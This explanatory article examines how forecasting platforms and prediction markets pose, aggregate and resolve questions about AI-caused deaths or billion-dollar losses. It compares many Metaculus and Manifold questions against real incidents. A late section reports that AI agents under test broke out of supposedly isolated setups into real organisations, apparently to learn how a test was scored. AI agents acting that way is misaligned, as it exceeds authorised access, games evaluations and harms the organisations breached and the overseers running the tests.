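# Crowd forecasts of deadly or costly AI incidents: how to read the questions, the probabilities and the markets

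## What these forecasts are and how a platform turns opinions into a probability

Crowd forecasts of AI incidents are probabilities that groups of volunteers, bettors or invited experts give to a stated harm by a stated date. The harm is usually a number of deaths, a financial loss, or either one. Websites have published such forecasts since about 2021. The best known comes from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. In its question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, users estimate the chance that such an event will cause at least 100 deaths, at least $1 billion in economic damage (in 2021 dollars), or both. One archived copy of the question shows a combined forecast of 75% from 135 people. By October 2025, the forecast was 80%, from 141 people.

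The 75% makes sense only alongside the same crowd's record on other questions. The event will either happen before 2032 or it will not, so the outcome alone cannot show that 75% was right and 60% was wrong. Metaculus says in *Less Noise, More Truth*, its account of its own method, that events its crowd gives a 70% chance happen roughly 70% of the time. Forecasters call this match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies calibration. Metaculus claims it for its record as a whole, which covers a wide range of subjects. A crowd can be well calibrated on average and still give probabilities that are too high or too low on one kind of question, and this could be true of questions about AI disasters.

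### Forecasting platforms

Users of a forecasting platform submit probabilities without buying anything. On Metaculus, a user opens a question, moves a slider to a probability, and can change it until the question closes. The platform combines everyone's entries into a single figure, the community prediction. Once the outcome is known, Metaculus scores each forecaster with a scoring rule, which its *Scores FAQ* defines as a mathematical function that turns a prediction and an outcome into a number.

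The headline probability depends on how the platform combines individual forecasts. According to Metaculus, the platform keeps only each person's latest forecast, leaves out bots by default, and orders the forecasts from oldest to newest. The *n*th forecast in that order gets a weight proportional to e^√*n*, so newer forecasts count more. The platform then takes the weighted median, the point with half of the total weight on either side.

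This formula heavily favours recent entries. With 135 current forecasts, the newest has about 41,000 times the weight of the oldest, and the newest 15 hold just over half the weight. If those 15 people all entered 90%, the community prediction would be 90%, whatever the other 120 had entered. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that on a question with *N* forecasters, about √*N* of them must enter or update a forecast to change the result substantially, which is about 12 people for 135 forecasters. The aim is a figure that changes when opinion really shifts, but not when one person enters an unusual forecast.

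By default, the platform also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it, so a forecast on a ten-year question lapses after one year. (Metaculus announced changes to this feature in June 2025.) Withdrawals can move the community prediction even when nobody has changed their mind. Metaculus gives the example of three forecasters at 80%, 60% and 20%, whose median is 60%. If the forecaster at 60% withdraws, the median of the remaining two is 50%. A rise or fall in the 2032 figure may therefore reflect news about AI or only a change in who is still taking part.

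Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not anchor the rest. After that, forecasters see the crowd's number before entering their own unless they have switched the display off. The 141 forecasts behind the 80% are therefore not all independent.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Polymarket and Kalshi run such markets with real money, and Manifold runs them with play money. *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, a June 2026 Scientific American article that first appeared in *Nature*, explains that users set the odds, rather than experts or a bookmaker. They buy and sell shares in the possible outcomes, and demand moves the price.

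A share's price can serve as a probability because traders buy or sell according to how likely they think the event is. Suppose a Yes share costs 25 cents and pays $1 if an AI incident kills 100 people before the deadline, and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the probability at *p* expects an average profit of *p* − 0.25 dollars per share. If she thinks the chance is 40%, she expects to gain 15 cents on average by buying, and her purchase pushes the price up. Another trader, who thinks the chance is only 10%, does better with a No share, which costs 75 cents and in his view has a 90% chance of paying $1. He also expects to gain 15 cents on average, and his purchase pushes the Yes price down. Only someone who puts the chance at exactly 25% has no reason to trade. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, and observers read that price as the market's forecast.

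Reading the price as a probability assumes that traders who disagree with it know about the market, have money to spare, and trust whoever decides the outcome. They must also be willing to wait for their money. A dollar paid in 2032 is worth less than a dollar today, so a share that won't pay out until then is worth less than the arithmetic above suggests.

Prediction markets can come close to a scientific projection, but their prices can also shift sharply. According to Scientific American, Polymarket and Kalshi put the chance that 2026 would be the hottest year on record at 34% and 32%, while climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's projection from satellite-era data put it at 28%. Traders can consult good models on that question. Polymarket's price for a hantavirus pandemic was 19% when news of an outbreak on a cruise ship broke in early May and 5% by the time the article appeared, with about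 $14 million traded. Richard Borghesi, who studies prediction markets at the University of South Florida, warns that a price may reflect short-term sentiment or the wording of the contract. AI incidents seem closer to the hantavirus case than to the weather, since traders have no accepted model to check a price against and dramatic news can easily sway them.

Manifold uses play money called mana (Ṁ). An archived copy of its market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* shows that the site was offering new users Ṁ1,000 in April 2025. Traders who lose mana lose standing on the site and have less to bet with. That is a weaker incentive to forecast carefully than the risk of losing savings, though some people take it seriously. Manifold users have posted many questions about AI disasters, including *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which is similar to the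 Metaculus question.

Markets and forecasting platforms also differ in how much weight they give each person's opinion. In a market, a trader with $10,000 at stake moves the price more than a trader with $10. On Metaculus, each person has one entry, weighted by its age rather than by the person's confidence. The blog post *Metaculus and medians* quotes a critic who objected to this. He was sure that Metaculus users overestimated the chance that Tether, a cryptocurrency, would collapse in 2021, but he could not back his view with a large bet, so his opinion counted no more than a guess. The post also gives the opposing argument, that allowing one vote per person and taking the median keeps wild answers from distorting the result. The critic's point is sound when the confident traders are also the informed ones, but it is harder to tell who is informed on a question about unprecedented accidents.

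### Resolution and void questions

A question is resolved when someone declares what happened, under written rules called the resolution criteria. On Metaculus, only the administrators can resolve a question. On Manifold, the user who created the market usually does it, and some creators keep considerable discretion. The creator of the Manifold market on AI forecasting mentioned above promised not to bet in it. The creator also promised that, if there was no clear result, the market would resolve to their own "subjective credence", which makes the price of such a market partly a forecast of one person's judgement.

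Some questions end without a Yes or a No. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish the facts, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question is flawed. It doesn't score the forecasts in either case. Manifold's equivalent is N/A, which returns the traders' mana. Forecasters therefore have a reason to care only about the cases in which the question resolves Yes or No, and the 75% is best read as the probability of Yes given that the administrators can decide between the two.

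The condition can matter. Metaculus once asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A credible press report would have been enough to resolve the question as Yes, but the administrators would have had to investigate every prediction market to justify a No, so they voided the question. Metaculus points out that forecasters who expect this treatment will gradually raise their forecasts, because a high forecast can't hurt their score if the question can only resolve as Yes or be voided. A question about $1 billion of AI damage could have a milder version of this problem if an incident spread its losses over many firms and some of them chose not to disclose their share.

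### Median and mean

The archived copy of the 2032 question that shows a median of 75% also gives a mean of 64.1%. The median is the middle forecast, so it stays the same if someone near the bottom moves from 20% to 1%, but the mean falls because it depends on the value of every forecast.

The median forecast is 75%, so half of the crowd is at 75% or above. For the mean to be as low as 64.1%, the other half must average 53% at most. If the upper half averages 85%, the lower half averages only about 43%. (This assumes that the median and the mean use the same weights.) A headline figure of 75% is therefore compatible with a large minority who give the event a 50% chance or less, some of them probably much less.

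On a companion question, where Metaculus set the bar at 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, the order is reversed. In a copy with 36 forecasters, the median was 25.0% and the mean 30.5%. Someone who disagrees with a forecast of 75% can go at most 25 points higher but up to 75 points lower, and at 25% most of the room is above. This explains both gaps, because the mean tends to lie nearer to 50% than the median does. Neither figure is the correct one, but when two sources differ by ten points, the reason may be that one reports a median and the other a mean.

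Means need even more care when the forecast is a quantity. The Manifold market *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* gives a probability for each of several bands of harm that an AI system might cause within any three-day period before the market's 2027 deadline. In a copy of the page from December 2025, the lowest band, up to 100 deaths or $100 million, had 64%, but the expected value at the top was 142 thousand deaths or $142 billion. Nearly all of that came from the 5% on the highest band, which has no upper limit. The other bands together could contribute at most about 6 thousand deaths or $6 billion.

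### Who asks and who uses the answers

Metaculus staff write many of the site's questions, and any registered user can propose others, which moderators select and edit. Research bodies also commission forecasts from people they choose. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and members of the public in May and June 2026. It asked them how likely an AI-driven event was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. A forecast can therefore depend heavily on who is asked, and Metaculus and Manifold users are self-selected.

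Metaculus names policymakers, researchers, journalists and companies as its audience, and in October 2025 it launched a policy forecasting challenge with RAND, the American research organisation. Some people borrow the questions and supply their own answers. In a list of AI predictions on Substack, Ren credits the Manifold community for many of the questions, some of them modified.

Other forecasters also use these numbers. In October 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that various calamities would kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. In a comment on AI, one of them cited Metaculus's 25% on the companion question with the higher bar, an AI incident causing 1,000 deaths or costing $200 billion by 2032. The copy of that question that shows the same 25% had only 36 forecasters. The Samotsvety forecaster used the figure as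 one clue to the chance of a death toll a thousand times larger. Any rough agreement between Samotsvety and Metaculus is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts.

Samotsvety used another method to combine its members' answers. Six of them gave a figure for AI: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group converted each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), took the geometric mean (the sixth root of the product of the six odds), and converted the result back into a probability. This gave 9.7%, which appears as 10% in the group's summary table. The median of the same six answers is 13%, and the plain average is about 17%.

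## What counts: thresholds, causes and deadlines

Two forecasts of an AI disaster can be far apart because their questions define the disaster differently. Each question's resolution criteria define it by the size of the harm and the date, but most of the differences between questions are in the rules on causes, human blame and evidence.

### The main questions

The question with the 75 to 80% forecast is Metaculus question 7814, and its companion with the higher threshold is question 21553. The fine print of both narrows the meaning of "malfunction" in their titles. An AI system has to behave unexpectedly, and a disaster does not count if a human ordered the system to cause it or if it resulted from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system.

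On Manifold, the creator of each market writes its rules. Oleg Eterevsky's market, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, has a separate answer for each year up to 2030. The market by waterlilly, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, covers only 2026 and requires more than $100 million in damage. The threshold is 500 deaths in Yoae's market, *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident*, and 1,000 in cc6's, *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*

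Scrooge McDuck, another Manifold user, built a question ladder, a set of questions that differ only in threshold or only in deadline. Its thresholds run from 100 deaths to 1 billion, and it includes *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* The market with bands of harm, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, copies a question that the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published in 2024.

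| Question | Platform | Threshold | Deadline | Cause required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7814 | Metaculus | 100 deaths or $1 billion (2021 dollars) | End of 2031 | AI malfunction, without harmful orders or human negligence | Metaculus administrators |
| 21553 | Metaculus | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion (2021 dollars) | End of 2031 | As for 7814 | Metaculus administrators |
| Eterevsky | Manifold | $1 billion, at $10 million a death | End of each year to 2030 | Direct result of an advanced AI's decisions, actions or output | Eterevsky, who promises not to bet |
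| waterlilly | Manifold | More than $100 million | End of 2026 | Loss of control, not misuse | Creator, from incident databases, official documents and major news outlets |
| Yoae | Manifold | 500 deaths | End of 2027 | Accident with AI as the direct cause | Creator, from official investigations |
| cc6 | Manifold | 1,000 deaths | End of 2035 | Use or misuse of AI as a primary cause | Creator or moderators, from an official report or major news outlet |
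| Scrooge McDuck | Manifold | 100 to 1 billion deaths | End of 2039 | Malicious, reckless or poor judgement by an AI | Creator, once there is a consensus |
| Carlini | Manifold | Bands of harm within three days | 2027 | AI as the primary cause, legally or morally at fault | Creator; the rules name no source of evidence |

### Malfunction or misuse

A rule that counts only malfunctions excludes disasters in which someone uses a working AI system to do harm, so it should lower the probability considerably. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, forecasters most often expected a major harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation. Infrastructure errors and transport accidents can count as malfunctions, but a cyberattack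 directed by a criminal does not, nor does a strike that an army orders and an AI carries out correctly.

Official definitions are wider. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Many disasters that fit this definition cannot resolve question 7814 as Yes.

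*What could small scale disasters from AI look like?*, a forum post, includes a draft of a very similar question with the same two thresholds but without the word "malfunction". One reader brought up MCAS, the flight-control software behind two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The reader did not think MCAS was AI, but could imagine a later system in which an AI component performs reasonably well and the way people use it causes the disaster. The reader argued that the criteria should separate that case from one in which the AI itself proves untrustworthy. The word "malfunction" in the Metaculus question roughly makes this distinction, whether or not the exchange influenced the wording.

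The description of waterlilly's market, which an AI wrote, is inconsistent about which causes count. The market appears to have one of the narrowest causes in the table, because it resolves No if the system was operating as designed or if the damage came from human misuse. But the description defines loss of control broadly enough to include any system that operates in ways its developers did not intend, which covers an ordinary malfunction. Later commentary contrasts "true loss of control" with poor design and with hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. A trader who goes by the definition has reason to pay more for Yes than one who goes by the commentary.

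cc6's market has the widest rules, which cover accidental and deliberate deaths and explicitly mention weapons. One trader bought Yes and linked to a New York Times article on AI weapons in Ukraine, commenting that such weapons would probably kill more than 1,000 people within ten years. That prediction is a good reason to bet Yes in this market, but it has almost no bearing on the Metaculus questions.

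Eterevsky's rule falls in between and depends on who does the planning. An event counts if a human simply tells an AI to cause a disaster and the AI works out how, but not if the AI serves as a research assistant. A trader received an answer from him that applied this rule to terrorists who build a bomb with ChatGPT's help. An ordinary bomb that they could have built from a manual would not count, but a new type of bomb that ChatGPT had invented and that made a much bigger explosion would.

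Engineered pandemics are harder to classify. Scrooge McDuck excludes cases in which an AI correctly follows the orders of someone authorised to give them. When a trader asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had designed the pathogen with AI, the creator had not decided. An obvious blunder by the staff or a poor safety record at the laboratory would weigh against counting it as an AI disaster, and a pathogen that owed its infectiousness and virulence largely to the AI would weigh in favour. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the same problem on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. He thought that someone using AI to build a pandemic was the most likely way for the market to resolve Yes, and then asked whether it would count.

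Uncertainty about which deaths count as caused by AI may also explain part of the spread in Samotsvety's answers on AI, which ran from 1% to 40%. The member who gave the highest answer put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%. They put the chance of a million AI-caused deaths in a year at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it did not, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%. For the 70%, they assumed that wars fought with AI count, but another comment said this was unclear.

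### Human negligence

Large accidents rarely have a single cause. If an AI system that runs a power grid fails and 100 people die, an inquiry will probably find that somebody skipped a test or ignored a warning. Under a strict reading of question 7814's fine print, that lapse could disqualify the event, while a looser reading excludes only disasters that resulted mainly from negligence. Either reading lowers the probability, and the strict one could lower it a great deal. We can't tell from the community prediction which reading forecasters used, or how many of them read the fine print at all.

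Manifold's question about a million deaths, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, has a similar rule. An incident counts only if the operators could not reasonably have predicted the AI's actions, and it does not count if they knew of the risks and ignored them. A disaster is therefore less likely to qualify if people already understood the danger well.

Eterevsky's rule is almost the opposite. A trader suggested a case in which staff failed to check on an AI although their contract required regular checks, and Eterevsky called it a clear Yes. The same lapse could rule the event out on Metaculus. Under the Carlini market's rules, a bridge collapse counts if an AI designed the bridge and no human reviewed the design, but not if an engineer who knew the AI was fallible signed the plans, because the engineer is then at fault. This rule keeps the probability lower as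 long as professionals sign off AI work, even if the signature becomes a formality.

If an inquiry blames both the software and its operators, two of the other markets could resolve differently from each other. cc6 allows humans to share responsibility if the AI was a primary cause. Yoae's market resolves No if the inquiry finds that AI was only a contributing factor.

### One event or a running total

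Most of the rules limit which deaths can go into the same total, and a fleet of self-driving cars shows how much this matters. Suppose that such cars, all running the same software, cause 10,000 deaths a year in separate crashes:

- **cc6:** The creator has ruled that deaths from a fleet add up over time, so the total would pass 1,000 in about five weeks. A report would still have to blame the AI.
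- **Carlini:** At-fault deaths from self-driving cars count together, but only within three days. The fleet would cause about 82 in that time and stay in the lowest band.
- **Yoae:** Connected incidents count as one accident if the same AI system causes them within 24 hours. That gives about 27 deaths, far short of 500.
- **Eterevsky:** Only a single event counts, so separate crashes never add up.

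The ruling on cc6's market applies even if the cars are safer than human drivers. A technology that saved thousands of lives could therefore cause the market to resolve Yes, and a forecaster who expects self-driving cars to succeed has a reason to bet on an "AI disaster". Counting deaths together in this way raises the probability, and raises it more as AI use grows, even if the systems become no more dangerous.

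Scrooge McDuck adds up deaths only if they come from the same source, such as one glitch that kills people over several months. This would cover a fault in cars' software but not a series of unrelated crashes. Deaths after the event also count, based on the best available estimate. Yoae stops counting six months after the accident and leaves out secondary effects.

Even a rule about single events can be hard to apply. One of Eterevsky's examples of a qualifying incident is a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves. Unless the deaths happened together, most people would call that 100 events with a common cause. If he counts it as one event, other slow harms from a single model may also qualify, and the market price should be higher than the single-event rule suggests.

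### Narrow models and falling share prices

Eterevsky also requires the AI system at fault to be "sufficiently advanced", which excludes traditional software bugs and simple machine-learning models with one narrow purpose, such as speech recognition. This lowers the probability, because much of the software that already controls machinery is narrow. But one of his examples is the crash of an aircraft with an AI pilot, which could be a very capable system that does only one thing. Scrooge McDuck requires only that the system relied on artificial intelligence for its decisions, and cc6 requires only that people were using it in the real world.

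The markets that count money differ on whether falls in share prices count. Eterevsky generally excludes stock market swings, including a fall in a company's shares after its chatbot says something embarrassing and a brief crash that soon reverses. waterlilly's market counts economic harm from market disruptions if it is measurable and directly attributable to the AI. Its description mentions a single false chatbot answer that wiped out $100 billion of shareholder value within hours, 1,000 times the market's $100 million threshold. A large company can lose $100 million in market value on an ordinary day, so Yes would be much more likely if the creator counted such falls. The main remaining obstacle would be the requirement of a loss of control.

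### How many dollars a death is worth

A threshold that can be met by either deaths or dollars implies a dollar value per death. Question 7814 sets its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, which implies $10 million per death. Eterevsky states the same value explicitly. Other questions imply very different values. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in financial losses as examples of catastrophic harm, and the ratio of those thresholds is $100,000 per death.

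| Question or survey | Deaths | Dollars | Implied dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Carlini question, Manifold | 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Question 7814, Metaculus | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Eterevsky, Manifold | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Question 21553, Metaculus | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
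| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The dollars per death implied by these thresholds differ by a factor of 20,000. At the low end, financial losses reach the threshold more easily than deaths do. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but someone could give that answer with a financial loss in mind and expect hardly any deaths. The definition also includes harms with no numerical threshold, such as a global collapse of democracy, and the paper acknowledges that its examples may not be equally severe. At the high end, the Forecasting Research Institute's question is in practice mostly about whether 50 people will die, because few disasters would cost $100 billion without killing that many.

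The death threshold in Metaculus question 21553 is ten times that in question 7814, and the dollar threshold is 200 times as high. If question 21553 kept question 7814's ratio of dollars to deaths, its threshold of 1,000 deaths would correspond to $10 billion, not $200 billion. An AI failure that killed 300 people and cost $50 billion would pass both thresholds in question 7814 but neither in question 21553.

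The higher thresholds therefore change the kind of disaster that counts as well as its size. Suppose that 1,000 possible disasters would satisfy question 7814, 900 through money and 100 through deaths, and that a disaster ten times as large is a tenth as likely. At the higher thresholds, 10 of the 100 deadly disasters would still count, but only 4 or 5 of the 900 costly ones. Deadly disasters would go from 10% of the qualifying cases to about 70%. These proportions are invented, but the deadly share rises whenever costly disasters become rarer with size about as fast as deadly ones do. Much of the drop from 75% to 25% between the two questions may therefore come from costly disasters that no longer count, so the drop isn't the crowd's estimate of how much less likely 1,000 deaths are than 100.

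Eterevsky adds deaths and damage together, so an event with 60 deaths and $500 million of damage counts as $1.1 billion and qualifies. The same event passes neither test in question 7814, which makes Eterevsky's threshold slightly easier to reach. Metaculus measures damage in 2021 dollars, so inflation raises the required amount in current dollars every year, while Eterevsky's $1 billion has no base year.

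### Who decides, and on what evidence

Even if a disaster meets a question's rules on size and cause, the question may not resolve as Yes if the evidence is missing. Yoae requires official investigators to name AI as the direct cause, which lowers the probability of a Yes. cc6 also accepts a credible report of such a finding from a major news organisation, and the creator or the moderators weigh the evidence in borderline cases.

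The sources listed in waterlilly's market include the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and an incident tracker at MIT. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the database records publicly documented allegations and does not independently judge every factual claim. The MIT AI Risk Initiative produces its incident data by running a language model over the database's reports, so an entry in both is not independent confirmation. Neither entry would prove that damage exceeded $100 million. A market creator who accepted one as proof would resolve the market as Yes more readily than one who wanted audited accounts.

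Some traders clearly take the creator's discretion into account. On Manifold's *The first real AI safety incident*, one wrote that he would gladly bet the price down to 20% if the criteria were stricter and did not rely on the creator's own assessment. *Long list of AI questions*, a catalogue of possible forecasting questions, contrasts Manifold's "anything goes" attitude with Metaculus's preference for explicit, rigorous questions. It words many of its own questions so that a "resolution council" could settle them, if a group were willing to do the work.

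Eterevsky plans to resolve a year as N/A, voiding its trades, if it has borderline events but no clear one. Suppose a trader gives a year a 20% chance of a clear AI disaster, a 30% chance of only a borderline one and a 50% chance of neither. If borderline events counted as No, a Yes share would be worth 20% of its full payout. Because he would void them, the fair price depends only on the other 70%, and is 20/70, or about 29%. One trader objected that voiding would also take back profits from earlier trades, and proposed resolving such cases to a percentage. Eterevsky was open to 50% but thought anything finer would be too subjective.

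### Reading the deadline

A later deadline can only raise the probability, but similar phrases can set deadlines a year apart. "By 2028" on Yoae's market means before 1 January 2028, while "in 2028 or earlier" on Eterevsky's includes the whole of 2028. A forecaster who, at the start of 2026, thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening in each year if it has not happened before should give it a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19% for the earlier deadline and 1 − 0.9³ = 27% for the later one.

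The evidence can have a deadline too. On cc6's market, the report attributing the disaster to AI must be public by the end of 2035, so a disaster that autumn might not count. The deadline matters more on waterlilly's market, which lasts only one year. Any incident in 2026 counts, including one from before the market opened, but its documentation must be public by 31 December. If companies need three months to add up and publish their losses, incidents in the last quarter of the year will probably not count.

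## Testing the wording against real incidents

Some recent events were large enough to meet the thresholds but didn't have the cause the questions require. Others came closer to the required cause, but nobody has shown that they did enough damage. The table applies three of the questions to six cases, ignoring the questions' date ranges.

| Event | Question 7814 | Eterevsky | cc6 |
|---|---|---|---|
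| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | No: no sign that AI was at fault | No: a traditional software bug | No: only deaths count |
| Share-price fall after DeepSeek's release, January 2025 | No: nothing malfunctioned | No: a stock market swing | No: only deaths count |
| Crashes of self-driving cars | No: separate events, each too small | No: same reason | Not yet: too few deaths in total |
| AI-guided weapons in Ukraine | No, if they hit their intended targets | Only for an unintended strike | Possibly |
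| Suicides linked to chatbots | No: separate deaths | Only if 100 deaths count as one event | Only if an inquiry ties 1,000 deaths to one system |
| Break-ins by AI agents, 2026 | Cause doubtful, loss unproven | Cause fits, loss unproven | No: only deaths count |

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, not counting Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, well above the $1 billion threshold. But CrowdStrike traced the crash to an ordinary programming error, in which one part of the software was written to take 21 inputs and received 20.

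A trader on *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* suggested that the outage might already count if ChatGPT or something similar had written the bug. Eterevsky was reluctant to fully blame the AI if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted the code. He pointed out that many programmers use smart autocomplete and nobody blames AI for their bugs.

After a trader asked about a $1 billion loss caused by a bug from the coding tool Claude Code, the creator of Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* made a similar view a formal rule. Faulty code doesn't count if a human approves it, but it does if the agent deploys it on its own. The question could therefore resolve differently for two identical outages, depending on whether a human approved the code.

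On Metaculus, a bug written by AI would also have to satisfy the rule on human negligence. CrowdStrike sent the update to all its customers at once instead of in stages, and a Metaculus administrator could reasonably call that negligent.

### The DeepSeek share-price fall

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model in January 2025, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. A reader of *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a comparison of Manifold and Metaculus forecasts, estimated the loss across the technology sector at around $1 trillion and asked whether it counted as a disaster caused by AI.

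The author replied that all but two of the questions in the comparison explicitly excluded it. One of the two is whether an AI-related disaster will kill a million people or cause $1 trillion of damage before 2070, and the reader's figure would just about reach that threshold. The author thought that the creators of both questions had more direct harm in mind than a reaction to a model's release. This is surely the sensible reading, since DeepSeek's model worked as intended and investors changed their minds about the companies' prospects. But a trader still has to rely on the creator to read the question that way.

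### Self-driving cars and weapons

In April 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a part. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver is supposed to stay alert. A commenter on Manifold argued that a Tesla driving itself into a truck could already qualify as an AI safety incident, because an autonomous system had malfunctioned and killed someone.

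Single crashes are far below every threshold in the main questions. Only cc6's running total could eventually include enough of them to matter, and its text expresses doubt that self-driving cars will cause many deaths. The regulator's finding of misuse could exclude a crash from question 7814 as human negligence, but cc6 counts deaths from the use or misuse of AI unless an inquiry attributes them to human error alone.

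AI-guided weapons in Ukraine are a harder case for cc6. The war has killed far more than 1,000 people, but casualty figures do not usually count deaths from AI-guided weapons separately from other drone and missile deaths. The creator would also have to decide whether strikes over several years form a "clearly linked chain of incidents", and whether the AI is a primary cause when a soldier picks the target and the software only guides the drone on its final approach. The ruling on self-driving fleets suggests cc6 might add the strikes together, but cc6 has not ruled on weapons.

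Other creators exclude most of these deaths. Eterevsky counts a strike only if the operators did not intend it and it would not have happened under manual control. In Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, a weapon that kills its intended target does not count as an incident. One trader bought Yes on a deadly military incident and wondered whether one had already happened, citing scattered reports from the war. The creator had heard of nothing that qualified and asked for a link.

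### Suicides linked to chatbots

Families have sued AI companies over the suicides of relatives who had confided in chatbots. In one case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The company denies causing his death.

This type of harm clearly fits Eterevsky's market, but the lawsuits concern individual deaths, and he would have to treat many deaths as one event. cc6 includes suicides but excludes diffuse, long-term effects unless an investigation ties a specific, countable number of deaths mainly to the system. A court might find a company liable for one death without ruling on the total, so even a series of successful lawsuits might not be enough. For question 7814, forecasters could also disagree about whether a chatbot that agrees with a suicidal user is behaving unexpectedly, since it may be doing roughly what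 its training encouraged.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems.

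These incidents are the closest match to the questions about loss of control. The agents did things their developers had not intended, which fits the definition in waterlilly's market, and Eterevsky lists an AI-led cyberattack as an example. But the cost of the break-ins is unclear. Without an accepted figure, nobody can show that they reached waterlilly's $100 million, let alone $1 billion. Much of the cost may also be indirect, such as staff time and delayed projects, while waterlilly requires damage directly attributable to the AI.

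One trader on Manifold found it hard to imagine an AI causing a $100 million loss-of-control incident without the autonomy to install itself permanently on unsecured servers. The Hugging Face attack suggests that autonomy and cost may be less closely linked than that, since hundreds of agents can cooperate in a real attack without causing a demonstrable loss of that size.

It is less clear whether the break-ins meet Metaculus's requirement on cause, because Anthropic's tests were misconfigured and an administrator could blame human negligence. The Hugging Face attack also doesn't qualify for the *Major company* market. That market covers damage to a company from an agent that its own insiders activated, but another company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

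### Who rules on a doubtful case

Under its *Rules for Competitions*, Metaculus makes all final decisions "at its sole discretion". Its *Question writing* guidelines forbid authors to give that power to themselves or to other users. The guidelines also say that Metaculus rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough. Working out whether negligence caused a $1 billion accident would take much longer. For its most important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to decide the outcome.

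Administrators can clarify the criteria while a question is open. But a clarification that changes the meaning is unfair to people who forecast under the old reading, so administrators prefer to clarify new questions. A serious dispute over negligence could lead them to annul a question as old as 7814.

Strict rules can also give an answer that few people accept. One participant in the discussion of *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* said Metaculus fairly often resolves questions against the clear common-sense answer because of a technicality. The participant also found the average Manifold market far too ambiguous, but thought many people wouldn't bother to ask questions if they had to be as precise as Metaculus requires.

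On Manifold, the creator's decision usually stands. Under Manifold's guidance, moderators can correct a ruling that everyone agrees is wrong, but not one that can be defended, "even if poorly". If the criteria are unclear and the creator has disappeared, three moderators can resolve the market if they all agree, and otherwise they void it. This rule could easily matter for the markets created by cc6 and Scrooge McDuck, which run until the end of 2035 and 2039 respectively, because either creator may have left the site by then.

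None of the main questions is on Polymarket, but its disputes show what can happen with real money at stake. Anyone can propose an outcome on Polymarket by posting a bond, typically $750, and the proposal stands if nobody challenges it within two hours. A challenger posts a bond of the same size, which starts a second round. If someone challenges the second proposal too, people who hold a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the outcome. They can choose Yes, No, an even split or "too early", according to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*

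The voters may have money on the result. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reports a Wall Street Journal analysis covering one year. In nearly one in five disputes, at least one voter had a stake in the bet, and in most disputes the ten largest holders had more than half the votes. The foundation behind UMA says it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and Polymarket says only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote. Kalshi settles disputes itself.

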